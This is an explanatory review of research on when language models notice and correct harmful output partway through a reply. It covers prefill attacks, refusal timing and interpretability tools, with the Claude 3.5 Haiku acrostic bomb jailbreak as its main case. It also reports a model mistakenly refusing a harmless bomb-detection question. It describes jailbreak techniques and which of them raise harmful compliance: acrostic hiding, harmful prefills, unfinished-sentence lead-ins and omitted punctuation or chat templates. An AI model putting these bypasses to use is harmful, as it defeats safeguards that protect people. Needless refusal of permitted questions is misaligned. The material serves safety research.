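# When within a response language models notice and correct harmful output

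## What does it mean for a language model to notice and correct harm while it writes?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon. The refusal usually comes at the start of the reply, but sometimes a model begins a harmful answer and stops partway to decline. Stopping in this way is a mid-response correction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, gave a sentence of weapon-making advice before refusing to continue. The timing of a correction matters because the reader already has whatever the model wrote before it.

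Researchers have proposed that a model's corrections of harmful output depend on the first words of the reply, on the ends of clauses and sentences, or on neither. To test these proposals, they write the start of a harmful reply themselves and observe how the model continues it, or they read and alter the model's internal activity while it writes.

### Tokens, chats and prefills

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special characters. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it replies, "The capital is Sydney. Actually, it is Canberra." The model writes this reply one token at a time. It first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, and uses these probabilities to pick "The". It then computes new probabilities, given the question and "The", and picks "capital". It continues this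 way until it picks a special token that ends the turn. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the error, "Sydney", is the fourth token, and the correction starts at the sixth, "Actually".

This procedure is called autoregressive generation. The model draws its next token $y_t$ from the distribution $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the reply so far (notation from Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). The procedure has no step for deleting earlier text such as "Sydney", so a model that has written something false or harmful can only add to it.

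A chat works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that software turns the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens to show who is speaking. In many formats, the last control tokens form the assistant header, which marks the start of the model's turn. Without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

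Someone other than the model can also write the opening of the reply. If a programmer places "The capital is Sydney" after the header, the model begins writing freely at the fifth token. The supplied text is called a prefill, and its length, here four tokens, is the prefill depth. Formally, the model draws its first free token $y_{k+1}$ from $P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$, where $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ are the $k$ supplied tokens.

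Prefill has everyday uses. A programmer who wants structured data can supply the first bracket of the reply, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for controlling formats and keeping a role-play character consistent. According to the software firm Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer support it. Anyone can prefill an open-weight model, because they can download it and run it themselves. An attacker can therefore begin the reply to a harmful request with agreement and let the model continue. Researchers studying timing can also use prefill to start a model at any point in a harmful reply and see whether it stops.

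Most of a chat model's readiness to refuse comes from a late stage of training, in which developers show it example replies and then reward or penalise replies that it produces itself. The example refusals typically open with the refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the structure of these examples affects needless refusals, includes rules for rewriting them that put the refusal statement first, follow it with at least two sentences of explanation, and move any refusal found elsewhere in the reply to the beginning. Trained models follow the same pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a test set of 330 harmful requests, the older model Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

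### Four events that can pass for noticing

Saying that a model "noticed" harm can mean that its internal activity distinguishes harmful text from harmless text (the harmfulness signal), or that some internal activity pushes the next tokens towards a refusal (the refusal signal). It can also mean that the model wrote a refusal, or that a separate program read the reply and cut it off.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. They compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction with its states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing control tokens. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When the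 model went on to answer a harmful request, its state tended to group with those for harmful requests at the earlier position and with those for accepted requests at the later one, so the two signals already differed before the reply began. *HARC* (2026) extends the measurement to tokens inside the reply, on the hypothesis that a model may still register harm there after an attack has got past its initial refusal.

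The model may write a refusal even later, or not at all. The fourth event happens outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that check a reply as it streams to the user and can end it partway. The software receiving the reply then gets a code marking the stop as a refusal, whereas a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. A user who sees only that the answer broke off could easily think the model corrected itself when another program stopped it.

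In the Australian reply, the four events could each happen at a different point. A researcher might be able to tell from the model's internal activity at "Sydney" that the city was wrong. The push towards a correction might build only at the full stop, and the written correction starts one token later. An outside fact-checker might intervene at "Canberra", too late to help.

### Three hypotheses about timing

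One view is that the first few tokens of a reply determine whether it will be harmful. Qi and colleagues found that the effect of safety training was concentrated in these tokens, and they attribute this to how the training works. People who write example replies do not naturally write ones that give half a harmful answer and then refuse. In the reward stage, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. The opening words also have a large effect in models without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the replies of the base version of Llama-2-7B with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. If this hypothesis is right, nearly all refusals should begin at the start of the reply. Once a reply has opened by agreeing to the request, the chance of refusing should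 drop and stay low, regardless of punctuation.

Another view is that models are more likely to correct harmful output just after a clause or sentence ends. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied requests that break off mid-sentence, so that the model has to finish the sentence. They divided each reply into the tokens before the sentence ends, the token that ends it, and everything after, and predicted harmful content mainly before the end and safety-related content mainly after it. The reasoning is partly grammatical. Hardly any refusal could follow "mix the flour with", but after a full stop the model can easily start one with "However" or "I". If this view is right, the chance of refusing should be low within each sentence, rise just after it ends, and fall again once the next is under way. Removing the punctuation should also delay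 refusals.

The remaining possibility is that a model can break off at any token. Refusals should then appear mid-phrase as well as at boundaries, with no peak at the start of the reply or the ends of sentences. A model may be able to break off this way on its own, or only with help. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that inserting a fresh assistant header partway through harmful replies brought refusals back at any depth. This is good evidence that a model can still refuse deep into a reply, but it does not show that the model would do so without intervention.

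The hypotheses can each be partly true, since training might strongly favour the opening and still leave smaller peaks at later boundaries. The share of refusals that follow a full stop also needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. If sentences average twenty tokens, only about one token in twenty comes directly after a full stop, so refusals placed at random would begin there about 5% of the time. If half of them began there, that would be roughly ten times the chance rate.

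### How researchers measure timing

The most direct measure is the refusal distance, which Kim and colleagues define as the number of tokens before a refusal phrase begins. The equivalent figure for the correction in the Australian reply is five. The definition assumes that the tokens before the refusal are harmful. Readers have to check this, because forty tokens of harmless preamble and forty tokens of harmful instructions give the same distance. The measure also requires a rule for where a refusal starts. The labelling instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) place the start at the declining clause, even when the sentence began earlier. In "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", the refusal starts at "but". Marking the start of the whole sentence instead would put every refusal at a sentence boundary and so produce the boundary pattern by definition. A warning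 that something is illegal does not count as a refusal on its own.

Refusal rate by prefill depth shows how quickly a model's tendency to refuse fades as the harmful text it is given to continue gets longer. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues cut harmful replies after a chosen number of tokens, let the model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". But 50 tokens are often enough to finish a sentence and start another, so the rate doesn't distinguish refusals that begin at the model's first token from those that begin after the sentence ends. The harmful text also came from another model, which the researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the model under test might never have written it on its own.

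Many published figures don't measure when in a reply the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if a stock phrase appears anywhere in it, up to 512 tokens, so a refusal at the first word scores the same as one at the three-hundredth. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, depends heavily on the judge. Kim and colleagues count any harmfulness above zero as a success. Struppek and colleagues, in their main results, require two automatic judges each to give a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 for help with the harmful task. A reply that gives one harmful sentence and then refuses could well count as a success under the first standard but not the second.

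A finer measure is the probability of a refusal word at each position, which also captures cases where the model could have refused but happened to pick another token. It is hard to know which words to count, because "I" opens many sentences besides refusals, and a refusal can begin in a relative clause that seems harmless at first. Lindsey and colleagues therefore examined by hand the plausible alternative tokens at each position and the text that followed from them. Even then, a low probability in mid-sentence may reflect only grammar, so it does not show that the harmfulness signal is absent.

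Researchers look for that signal with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe can detect that a model has registered harm even while the model writes the harmful answer without a pause, but its readings depend on what it was trained on. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on one standard list of harmful requests. It gave an average score of 0.97 out of 1 on requests in that style and only 0.49 on unsafe requests in other wording. Readings also depend on the token. Zhang and colleagues' probes reached over 99.5% accuracy on the tokens of an inserted assistant header and did substantially worse on the last token the model had written. A weak reading at an ordinary word therefore does not prove that the model has not registered the harm. The inserted header also gives the model something new to process, so the signal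 it reveals may not have existed in that form in the undisturbed reply. More generally, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) points out that information a researcher can recover from a model's activations may not influence what the model does.

Steering addresses that limit by changing chosen activations while the model is writing, so that researchers can see whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues used it to separate the two internal signals. They asked models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at no, even though strengthening that signal readily makes models refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for example, it made a model decline to describe the health benefits of yoga.

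Steering experiments need controls because any large disturbance to a model's internal state can change its behavior. Kwon took a model that was complying under a prefill and replaced its internal state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests. Refusals returned in 100% of cases, but the same happened with the average state for harmless requests, so the first result is not evidence of an effect specific to harm.

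With suitable controls, steering can show where in a text a model makes a choice, which can be well before it writes the words. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet and altered the internal activity that represented the planned rhyme, at one token position at a time. The final word of the second line changed only when they altered the activity at the line break before that line.

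When a refusal begins just after a full stop, its position doesn't show when the model detected the harm. The model may have detected it in the request, before writing anything, but continued until a new sentence gave it a chance to refuse. It may instead have detected the harm halfway through the sentence, from its own words, or only at the full stop. The text is identical in each case, but probes at the earlier tokens can show whether the harmfulness signal was already there. If the signal was weak, and strengthening it at one of those tokens makes the refusal start earlier, late detection plausibly caused the delay. If the signal was strong all along, the delay arose between detecting the harm and acting on it.

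## Why did Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse only after its first sentence?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a token-by-token analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected itself partway through a response about making a bomb. When the researchers asked directly how to make one, the model refused from its first word, "I". They then tried a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. This one hid the word "bomb" in an acrostic. The model had to put together the first letters of a short phrase and explain how to make the thing they spelled, answering immediately without first reasoning in writing.

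The model wrote the decoded word and a full stop, then a sentence that began "To make a bomb," and listed ingredients. After the full stop that ended this sentence, it wrote "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the refusal distance is 19. Those 19 tokens include the full stop after the decoded word and the comma after "To make a bomb". The model could have started a refusal at either place, so an explanation of its timing has to cover why it continued at both and refused only after the second full stop.

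### Attribution graphs

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and artificial neurons then process the information at each position separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for them, made up of 30 million units called features. Only a tiny fraction of the features are active at any one token, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word, a topic or a type of request. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

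An attribution graph is a map of how the active features led to one chosen output token. The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. All the arrows into $t$ add up to its total input. A researcher can therefore start at a word such as "However", see which features pushed the model towards it and which pushed against it, and follow the arrows back towards the prompt. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the most influential nodes and group similar features by hand.

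The substitute doesn't capture all of the model's activity. The graph represents the rest as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own, so causes can't be traced back past them.

The calculation also treats as fixed the model's attention, which is how much it reads from each earlier position at every point in the text. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Sally". The graph shows that the second "Sally" came from the first, but not why the model attended to that word rather than any other.

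The arrows describe the substitute model, which might reach the same output by a different route from the original. The researchers therefore use a graph to form hypotheses, which they test by steering the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that graphs predicted the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers after the change, but much less well many layers after it.

### Recognising the request

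In the graph for the direct question, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead to refusal and the word "I". The acrostic prevented the first step. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model assembled the decoded word from separate pieces. One group of features pushed for a word starting with B, others pushed for the later letters, and nothing inside the model combined the pieces into the idea of a bomb. The model had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong and writing a non-word. Harmful-request features often activate on the tokens just before the model's turn, but here two such features reached only about 2% of their level under the direct question, so the model had little basis for refusing until it had written the word.

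That doesn't explain the next step, because by then the model had written the word "bomb". The researchers looked for harm-related features on that word and found two plausible candidates, active at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached when the model was asked the question directly. Features for explosives and for a request for instructions were also active, but the features for making a bomb were not. The researchers hypothesize that the model had failed to connect "how to make one" in the user's message with "bomb" in its own reply.

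The model in effect joined "make" and "bomb" by accident. The graphs for the tokens in "make a bomb" suggest that it produced them mostly by copying and following grammar, with no strong pathway towards refusal. Once it had restated the request in its own words, the two words appeared together, and the features for making a bomb became roughly 80% as active as they were under the direct question.

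To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues turned on one of the "make a bomb" features early, at the decoded word. This changed the most likely first word of the next sentence from "To" (87% probability) to "I" (85%), and the model refused immediately. For comparison, they turned on a feature for bombs in general, which raised the probability of "I" only to 6%, even at fifty times its normal strength. The effect therefore depended on the feature's content, not just the size of the change. The experiment is good evidence that recognising the request would have produced an earlier refusal. But because the successful change was also large, at ten times the feature's later level, the experiment can't show how much recognition the model would have needed.

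The first part of the delay therefore looks like late detection. The model's first word was followed by a full stop, where grammar would have allowed a refusal, but the model continued because it had little internal signal of harm.

### Finishing the sentence

After "To make a bomb," the model had the signal but still wrote roughly a dozen more tokens before refusing. The graph at this point contains some features that favour giving instructions and others that favour refusing. Lindsey and colleagues tracked the probabilities through the rest of the sentence.

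| Text the model had just written | What was likely to come next |
|---|---|
| The opening phrase and its comma | "I", followed by a refusal: about 5% |
| The verb after the comma | The first ingredient: 56%. About 30% of completions avoided answering |
| The first word of the first ingredient | A word completing its name: over 99% |
| The comma after the first ingredient | Another ingredient: over 99% |
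| The second ingredient | The third ingredient: over 99.9% |
| The full stop | "However": 59%. An opening bracket: 15%. "I": 12%. "But": 12% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku could start refusing partway through a sentence, provided that the grammar allowed it. One word after the comma, it could still give its verb a vague object and add a relative clause saying that it would not give instructions. About 30% of completions did this. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 5%, which covers only refusals starting at that exact token, while the 30% covers completions that turn into refusals over the next few words. (An overview diagram in the paper gives 7% for the earlier figure.)

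Once Claude 3.5 Haiku had begun to name a specific ingredient, it had very few ways to switch to a refusal. It needed to finish the name and then the list. Even after the first comma in the list, it named another ingredient more than 99% of the time. A comma between two items leaves the sentence unfinished. Punctuation seems to have mattered here only where it completed a grammatical unit and left the model free to start a new one.

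The timing of the refusal also depended partly on the prompt's wording. The researchers replaced one word of the acrostic phrase with another that began with the same letter, which left the hidden word and the task unchanged. The model then refused with high probability straight after "To make a bomb,", before naming any ingredient. The 5% figure therefore applies to only one prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku could refuse before the end of its first sentence, but refusal became very likely once the sentence ended. In the reply that the researchers analysed, the model "only managed to pivot to refusal" after it had completed a grammatical sentence, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes for general readers as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. In other likely continuations of the same prompt, and in replies to close variants of it, the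 model refused sooner.

### At the full stop

Within one token, the model went from being almost certain to continue to an 83% probability of "However", "I" or "But". Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for "However" and traced the word to two groups of features. One group represents harmful requests and receives input from bomb-making features, which had activated on the model's own phrase "To make a bomb". The other group consists of "new sentence" features, which are active on tokens such as full stops. Together they make a word that signals a change of direction more likely. The researchers suggest that the model may have been ready to refuse but did not do so until it could start a new sentence.

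Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and "I" more likely. "I" is the blunter opening the model uses when it refuses a direct question. At the full stop, two ways of refusing therefore competed with each other as well as with carrying on.

If the model needed a new sentence to refuse, removing the "new sentence" features should stop the refusal. The researchers set these features to zero and ran the model in two ways. In the first run, they froze attention, so that every position read from the same earlier positions as in the original reply. The probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, and that of "I" rose from 12% to 81%. The model still refused, but more directly. This result alone suggests that the "new sentence" features affect only the wording of the refusal.

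In the second run, attention could respond to the change. The model continued with "then", at a probability of 98%, and gave a further step of the instructions instead of refusing. The same change had left the refusal in place in the first run.

The difference must come from attention, because nothing else differed between the runs. When attention is frozen, the "new sentence" features can act only through the connections drawn in the graph. When it is free, removing the features also changes which earlier text the model attends to, and this second effect determined whether it refused. The graph correctly shows that the features favour "However", but it leaves out their effect on attention, which is more important because it makes a refusal possible at all. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the key mechanism does not appear in their graphs.

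At least two mechanisms could explain this result. The start of a new sentence might cause the model to attend back to "make a bomb" and carry the harmfulness signal forward to where it can affect the next word. If so, a model that writes long sentences would make this check less often. Alternatively, the change might have made the model treat its sentence as unfinished, so that it kept attending to the list, as the lower-case "then" after a full stop suggests. In that case, the end of a sentence only releases the model from the pressure to finish what it was saying, and any construction that allows a change of direction should work as well, as the vague object and relative clause did earlier in the sentence. The experiment can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

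The researchers also tested the hypothesis through the prompt, by asking the model to leave out punctuation. In the exchange they print, the model continued past the point where it had previously refused, added further steps and never refused. They say this can make the jailbreak "somewhat more effective". The result fits the hypothesis, but it is a single exchange, and they don't report how often the model refused with or without the request. The added request also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to punctuation, and swapping one word of the acrostic was already enough to move the refusal.

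### Momentum in the other direction

If being partway through a sentence can keep a model giving harmful instructions, it might also keep a model going with a refusal that it should not have started. Two members of the team describe such a case, from a related prompt, in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The team asks readers to treat these preliminary notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

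In this prompt, the user spelled the word out with spaces between the letters instead of hiding it in an acrostic, and the model refused at its first word. The researchers had expected features for making a bomb to drive the refusal, as in the earlier graphs, but this graph contained no features that seemed specific to making one. They reasoned that if the word "make" played so small a part, changing it should make little difference. They replaced it with "detect", which turned the request into a harmless question about safety. The model still refused, saying that it did not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the user had not asked for any. It answered the detection question in full when the word was hidden in an acrostic, and it also answered an ordinary question about how to detect a bomb.

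The researchers then drew a graph for the word "creating". By that point the model had begun a refusal with "I do not provide", so it had to name something it would decline to provide. The graph shows the idea of a bomb combining with this need to produce "creating". Steering supported the explanation. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for refusing, the model ended the sentence with "bomb detection", which described the question accurately but is not a topic it normally refuses. When they instead suppressed the features for saying "bomb", it ended with identifying or detecting specific people or groups, which it does refuse but is unrelated to bombs. The researchers concluded that grammatical coherence can help a refusal as well as hinder it.

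This supports the grammatical part of the original explanation, because the pressure to finish a sentence appears here without any harmful content. But after the model finished the sentence with its mistaken refusal, it did not go back to answer the question. Instead, it advised the user to contact the police if they were worried about safety. If sentence ends reliably prompted a model to check what it had just written, we would expect a correction here. The simpler reading is that a sentence end lets a model change direction when something is already pushing it to do so, and that nothing was pushing this model to change direction after the mistaken refusal.

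When the letters were spaced out, the model refused without using features specific to making a bomb, so the chain from "bomb" to "making a bomb" to refusal is not its only route to a refusal. Anthropic could not identify the other route because tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

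### Tracing attention

Four months after the original study, some of the same researchers filled part of the gap in the method with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Attention gives each earlier position a score, and the model reads more from positions with higher scores. The score has the form $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ is the model's internal state at the current position, $x_k$ is its state at the earlier position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned in training. If each state is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers can then see which pairs led the model to attend to a particular position.

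In the Aunt Sally example, the model relied partly on a feature on the word "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the attention score calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and guessed other common names for aunts. Their worked examples also cover antonyms, multiple-choice questions and the checking of simple facts, but they did not return to the jailbreak.

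The November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* has the closest later evidence on harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In most cases, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option, so the model could apparently still tell which answer was right. But features that detect harm in the text interacted with a refusal feature at the position where the model was about to answer, which reduced how much the model's attention read from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only where it fed into a subset of attention units in the middle layers had the same effect.

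So harm and refusal features in the same model can change the output by changing which tokens the model attends to. This makes an attention-based explanation of the jailbreak more plausible, but it is not yet evidence for one. In that task, the model only had to pick a letter, the harmful intention was in the prompt from the start, and there was no half-written sentence to finish.

### How far the case generalises

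Some parts of the explanation for the delay are better supported than others. The evidence for late detection is strong for this prompt, because turning on the missing feature made the model refuse sooner and turning on a related feature did not. The evidence that grammar then delayed the refusal is fairly good, since the probabilities closely follow the structure of the sentence. The claim that sentence ends themselves cause refusals has the weakest support, because it depends on one steering result whose mechanism is unknown and one exchange without punctuation.

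This evidence comes from a single model and a small family of prompts about the same weapon. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism can occur but not how often. They also warn that different jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms. In this one, the acrostic kept the model from recognising the request until it was partway through the answer. If a harmful prefill instead follows an openly harmful request, the model may have recognised the harm before the reply begins, and only the delay between recognising it and refusing would apply.

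Among their open questions, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether punctuation and other delimiters generally help a jailbroken model to correct itself.

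## Do other models also wait for the end of a sentence, and can this be exploited?

If models generally put off refusing until a sentence ends, a request that leaves its sentence unfinished should draw more harmful text from them than the same request ending in a question mark. Kim and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models in a July 2026 study. They drew up 210 harmful questions from OpenAI's usage policies, thirty in each of seven categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Each question had a complete form, which ended in a question mark, and several unfinished forms, which replaced the question mark with a comma and the first few words of a clause for the model to complete. A harmless equivalent would be a question about keeping bees that trails off after "for example".

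These nine kinds of lead-in introduced a method, a numbered step, the first item in a sequence, a tool, an example, a source, an agreement, a hypothetical case or a correction. The models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B (made by Meta), Gemma 3 in two sizes (Google) and Qwen3 in two sizes (Alibaba), plus the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1 and reported where any refusal began.

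### Where the refusals fall

Kim and colleagues split each reply at the token that ended the user's sentence. When the models refused an unfinished request, they mostly did so after that token, and most of the harmful content came before it. The refusal distance was longer for unfinished requests than for complete ones, and longer still when the researchers added an instruction never to end the sentence.

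This is weaker evidence for the boundary hypothesis than it looks, because the part after the split contains the whole rest of the reply. If a reply runs to 200 tokens and its first sentence ends at token 20, a refusal placed at random would come after that sentence 90% of the time. To show that the sentence end itself matters, the researchers would need to compare how many refusals begin in the first token or two after it with how many begin halfway through a later sentence, but they don't report those counts. The positions may also be inaccurate, because the judge had to report the character at which each refusal started, and language models often count characters badly.

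An earlier workshop version of the study, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), has more useful figures. It separates replies that were harmful and never refused from replies that began harmfully and then refused. The table gives its results for the lead-in that introduces a method. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of harmful openings that the model then corrected.

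| Model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then refused | Harmful openings corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | 26% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 70% | 3% | 4% |

These models therefore often corrected themselves mid-response, and two of them usually did so once a harmful sentence had begun. With complete questions, no model corrected itself in more than 5% of replies, mainly because the models seldom began a harmful answer. Leaving the sentence open made the models comply more often, but it also moved many of their refusals from the start of the reply to later in it.

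The base version of Llama almost never refused at the end of a sentence, so a sentence end does not produce a refusal on its own. The chat models' refusals must also depend on something they learned in training.

Even in a chat model, the effect of the sentence end varied with the lead-in. When the lead-in introduced an example instead of a method, the chat version of Llama gave harmful replies without refusing about as often as with the method lead-in (39% of replies), but it began harmfully and then refused in only 5%. It therefore corrected about 11% of harmful openings, compared with 39% after the method lead-in. Both lead-ins start a sentence that the reply then finishes, so the boundary hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the difference.

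In the workshop paper by Kim and colleagues, adding the instruction to keep the sentence going raised harmful answers from about 30% to 50% and cut refusals from 45% to 27%. But the instruction also asked for endless elaboration, which could reduce refusals whatever the punctuation, since refusals are short. A fairer control would ask for an equally long answer in short sentences. If sentence ends help models to refuse, models should refuse earlier under that control.

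According to the workshop paper, the probability of a refusal is approximately zero while a harmful sentence is incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample, because it sometimes switched from answering to refusing partway through its first sentence. Both sets of results fit a weaker claim, that refusing mid-sentence is hard and that the difficulty depends on the words already written.

### How large is the effect?

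Overall, Kim and colleagues report harmful answers to 26.4% of complete requests and 38.4% of unfinished ones. They count any score above zero as harmful, which is a low threshold, since their instructions to the judge describe scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the figures to 13.8% and 25.0%, and raising it to 0.8 lowers them to 9.2% and 17.5%, so most of the gap remains. Almost no answers in either condition score above 0.9.

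Kim and colleagues also had people judge one subset, the chat version of Llama answering complete questions and questions with the lead-in that starts a sequence. People rated 24.8% of the replies to complete questions and 47.1% of the replies to unfinished ones as harmful, compared with 32.9% and 63.3% for the Gemma judge. Gemma therefore overcounted by 8 percentage points on complete questions and 16 on unfinished ones, contrary to Kim and colleagues' argument that any bias in the judge would affect both conditions equally. The effect on this subset is still large by human judgement, at 22 points instead of 30. On XSTest, a public test set with 200 unsafe requests, the same model's rate of harmful replies rose from 59.0% to 75.1%.

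The result changes a good deal with the chat template, the control tokens that mark whose turn it is.

| Model | Format | Complete | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | No template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | No template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

Without a template, the unfinished question acts much like a prefill, because the model's first token has to continue the sentence. With a template, the question stays in the user's message, and the model can begin a new sentence.

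Adding the template reduced Llama's gap from 25 points to 1.5. The remaining gap is no evidence of an effect, because with only 210 complete questions, sampling error on the 16.7% figure alone is about 5 points either way. The human-judged figures above were probably for replies written without the template, because the judge's 32.9% for complete questions is identical to the no-template figure. If so, they describe how Llama completes raw text, which is not how people normally use a chat model.

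The same may be true of some of the overall figures. In one printed example, Qwen3 32B responds to a complete question about making a bomb by writing another line as the user, saying they want to test it in the backyard. A model would be unlikely to do this if it had just read an assistant header.

Qwen3 4B's gap instead grew from 8 points to 23 when the researchers added the template. Its style may account for part of its high overall rate. Kim and colleagues note that it tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing outright, and a judge could easily score such a reply slightly above zero. That would raise both of Qwen's figures but wouldn't explain the gap between them. The 23-point gap is the study's best evidence that an unfinished request can work on a model in its normal chat format. Grammar alone can't explain it, because a model starting its own turn was free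 to write "I can't help with that."

So the boundary effect is exploitable, at least on some open-weight models. It is less clear how much it adds to an attacker's options. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the template, but they can also prefill the reply or alter the model's activations. On a hosted service, the provider's software normally adds the template, and the evidence for that case covers only two models, one with a large gap and one with none.

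There is little evidence about proprietary models. Kim and colleagues tried the unfinished questions on two older OpenAI models. The average harmfulness score for each lead-in was between 0.052 and 0.095 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 0.017 and 0.041 for GPT-4o, well inside the range that the judge's instructions describe as harmless. Kim and colleagues give no matching averages for complete questions, so even these small scores can't be attributed to the unfinished sentences. They had trouble testing other hosted models, including Claude, because safety measures around those models cut many replies short.

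### Lead-ins that made models safer

Unfinished sentences that introduced a method or a numbered step produced the most harmful text. Those that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction produced less of it than the complete question did.

Kim and colleagues propose that a lead-in works better when a refusal would follow it less naturally. The correction fits this well, because a word such as "Actually" signals a change of course, and a refusal is one such change. A refusal follows less naturally after a phrase that introduces a tool, because the sentence then needs a noun.

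The numbered step is harder to explain this way because it ends in a colon, after which the model may write any full sentence, including a refusal. If this lead-in keeps a model giving the harmful answer, it is probably because a numbered step normally opens a set of instructions. That expectation about the kind of text can last beyond a single sentence. The ranking also varied between models, and in GPT-4o the numbered step had the lowest average score of the nine.

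The researchers did not measure how naturally a refusal could follow each lead-in, so their hypothesis rests on intuition about the phrases. To test it, one could attach the same lead-ins to harmless questions and measure the probability a base model assigns to a refusal after each one. If the hypothesis is right, the lead-ins after which a refusal is least probable should draw out the most harmful text.

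### Termination and continuation neurons

Kim and colleagues also looked inside two of the models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, for neurons that control when a sentence ends. They call a neuron a termination neuron if its activity rises and falls with sentence-ending punctuation. In symbols, neuron $n$ in layer $l$ qualifies if

$$\text{Corr}\big(h_{l,n}(t),\ \mathbb{1}[y_t \in \{\,.\;?\;!\,\}]\big) \geq 0.25,$$

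where $h_{l,n}(t)$ is its activation at token $t$ and the second term is 1 at a sentence end and 0 elsewhere. A correlation of 0.25 is low. A neuron can pass this test when sentence ends account for only about 6% of the variation in its activity.

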